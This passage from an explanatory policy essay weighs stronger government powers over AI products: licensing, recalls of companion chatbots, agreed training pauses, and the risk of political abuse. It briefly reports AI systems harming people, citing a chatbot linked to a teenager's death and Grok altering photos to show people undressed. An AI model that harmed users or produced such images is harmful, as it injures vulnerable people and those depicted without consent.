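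Experience with medicines supports both sides of the argument over licensing. In 1960 and 1961 an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, few of them in the United States. After Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, the number of new drugs fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that patients had lost more from the tighter rules than they had gained. Critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been ineffective. For AI, the case for licensing depends on how much harm a wrongly approved model could do, so it is stronger for the few most capable models than for every chatbot.

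In 2026, Brookings, an American think tank, published a proposal for a recall regime for companion chatbots. Companies could still launch products freely, but the government could act when a pattern of harm appeared. This would fill a gap in American recall laws, for online chatbots. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death, and a regulator with recall power might have acted sooner.

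The law would have to define a defect in a product whose answers vary. One bad answer in a million conversations could be bad luck if it concerned a film, but a serious failure if it concerned a suicide. The regulator would therefore need the company's data on how often the model fails in dangerous situations. It would also need remedies other than a shutdown, such as an age limit or a gradual withdrawal. A law that protected only users would not help people like those whose photos Grok altered to show them undressed.

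An agreed pause addresses competition most directly, because every developer stops at once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The letter gave companies no assurance that their competitors would stop too.

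Withdrawing products is much easier to agree on than pausing training. Anyone can check whether a rival's chatbot still answers, but an outsider may need access to a data centre's computers or their records to confirm that a training run has stopped. Agreements between competitors can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could similarly use a safety agreement to keep prices high or safeguards weak, so a government should approve any pause and decide when it ends.

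### The case against stronger powers

Every remedy that removes dangerous products sooner will also remove some harmless ones. A regulator that wrongly leaves a product on sale has to answer to victims and journalists. If it wrongly withdraws one, the people who lose out are harder to see, such as a patient whose illness a program would have caught or a passenger who would have been safer in a robotaxi. Officials therefore have a personal reason to be too strict, which is the opposite of the leniency that developers' financial interests encourage.

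How much evidence a regulator should need to withdraw a product depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a one-month suspension would cost users $20 million in lost benefits, while the suspected fault would cause $200 million of harm in that month. The suspension is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the fault is real. It also gives the regulator time to find out whether the fault is real. An order that lasts for years should require better evidence, because the regulator has had time to collect it and the lost benefits keep growing.

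Political abuse is harder to guard against. A government that can switch off a chatbot can do so because it dislikes what the chatbot says about it, and the methods Indonesia and Malaysia used against Grok would work just as well against a newspaper. The US order against Anthropic also raised suspicions of a political motive, and without a published standard, neither a court nor the public could easily check the administration's denial.

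Politics can also keep a product on the market. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in its challenge to a €120 million fine from the European Commission. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks and other breaches, not Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months. Vergnolle fears that American pressure could weaken the Grok investigation too.

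Some of these risks are reasons to limit the power rather than withhold it. The law could require a regulator to publish its evidence, apply the same test to comparable products and defend the order before an independent court within days. Emergency orders could expire after a month unless the court extends them. Governments could also compensate companies for suspensions that a court later finds unjustified, but a regulator with a small budget might then hesitate to act against a large developer even when action was justified.
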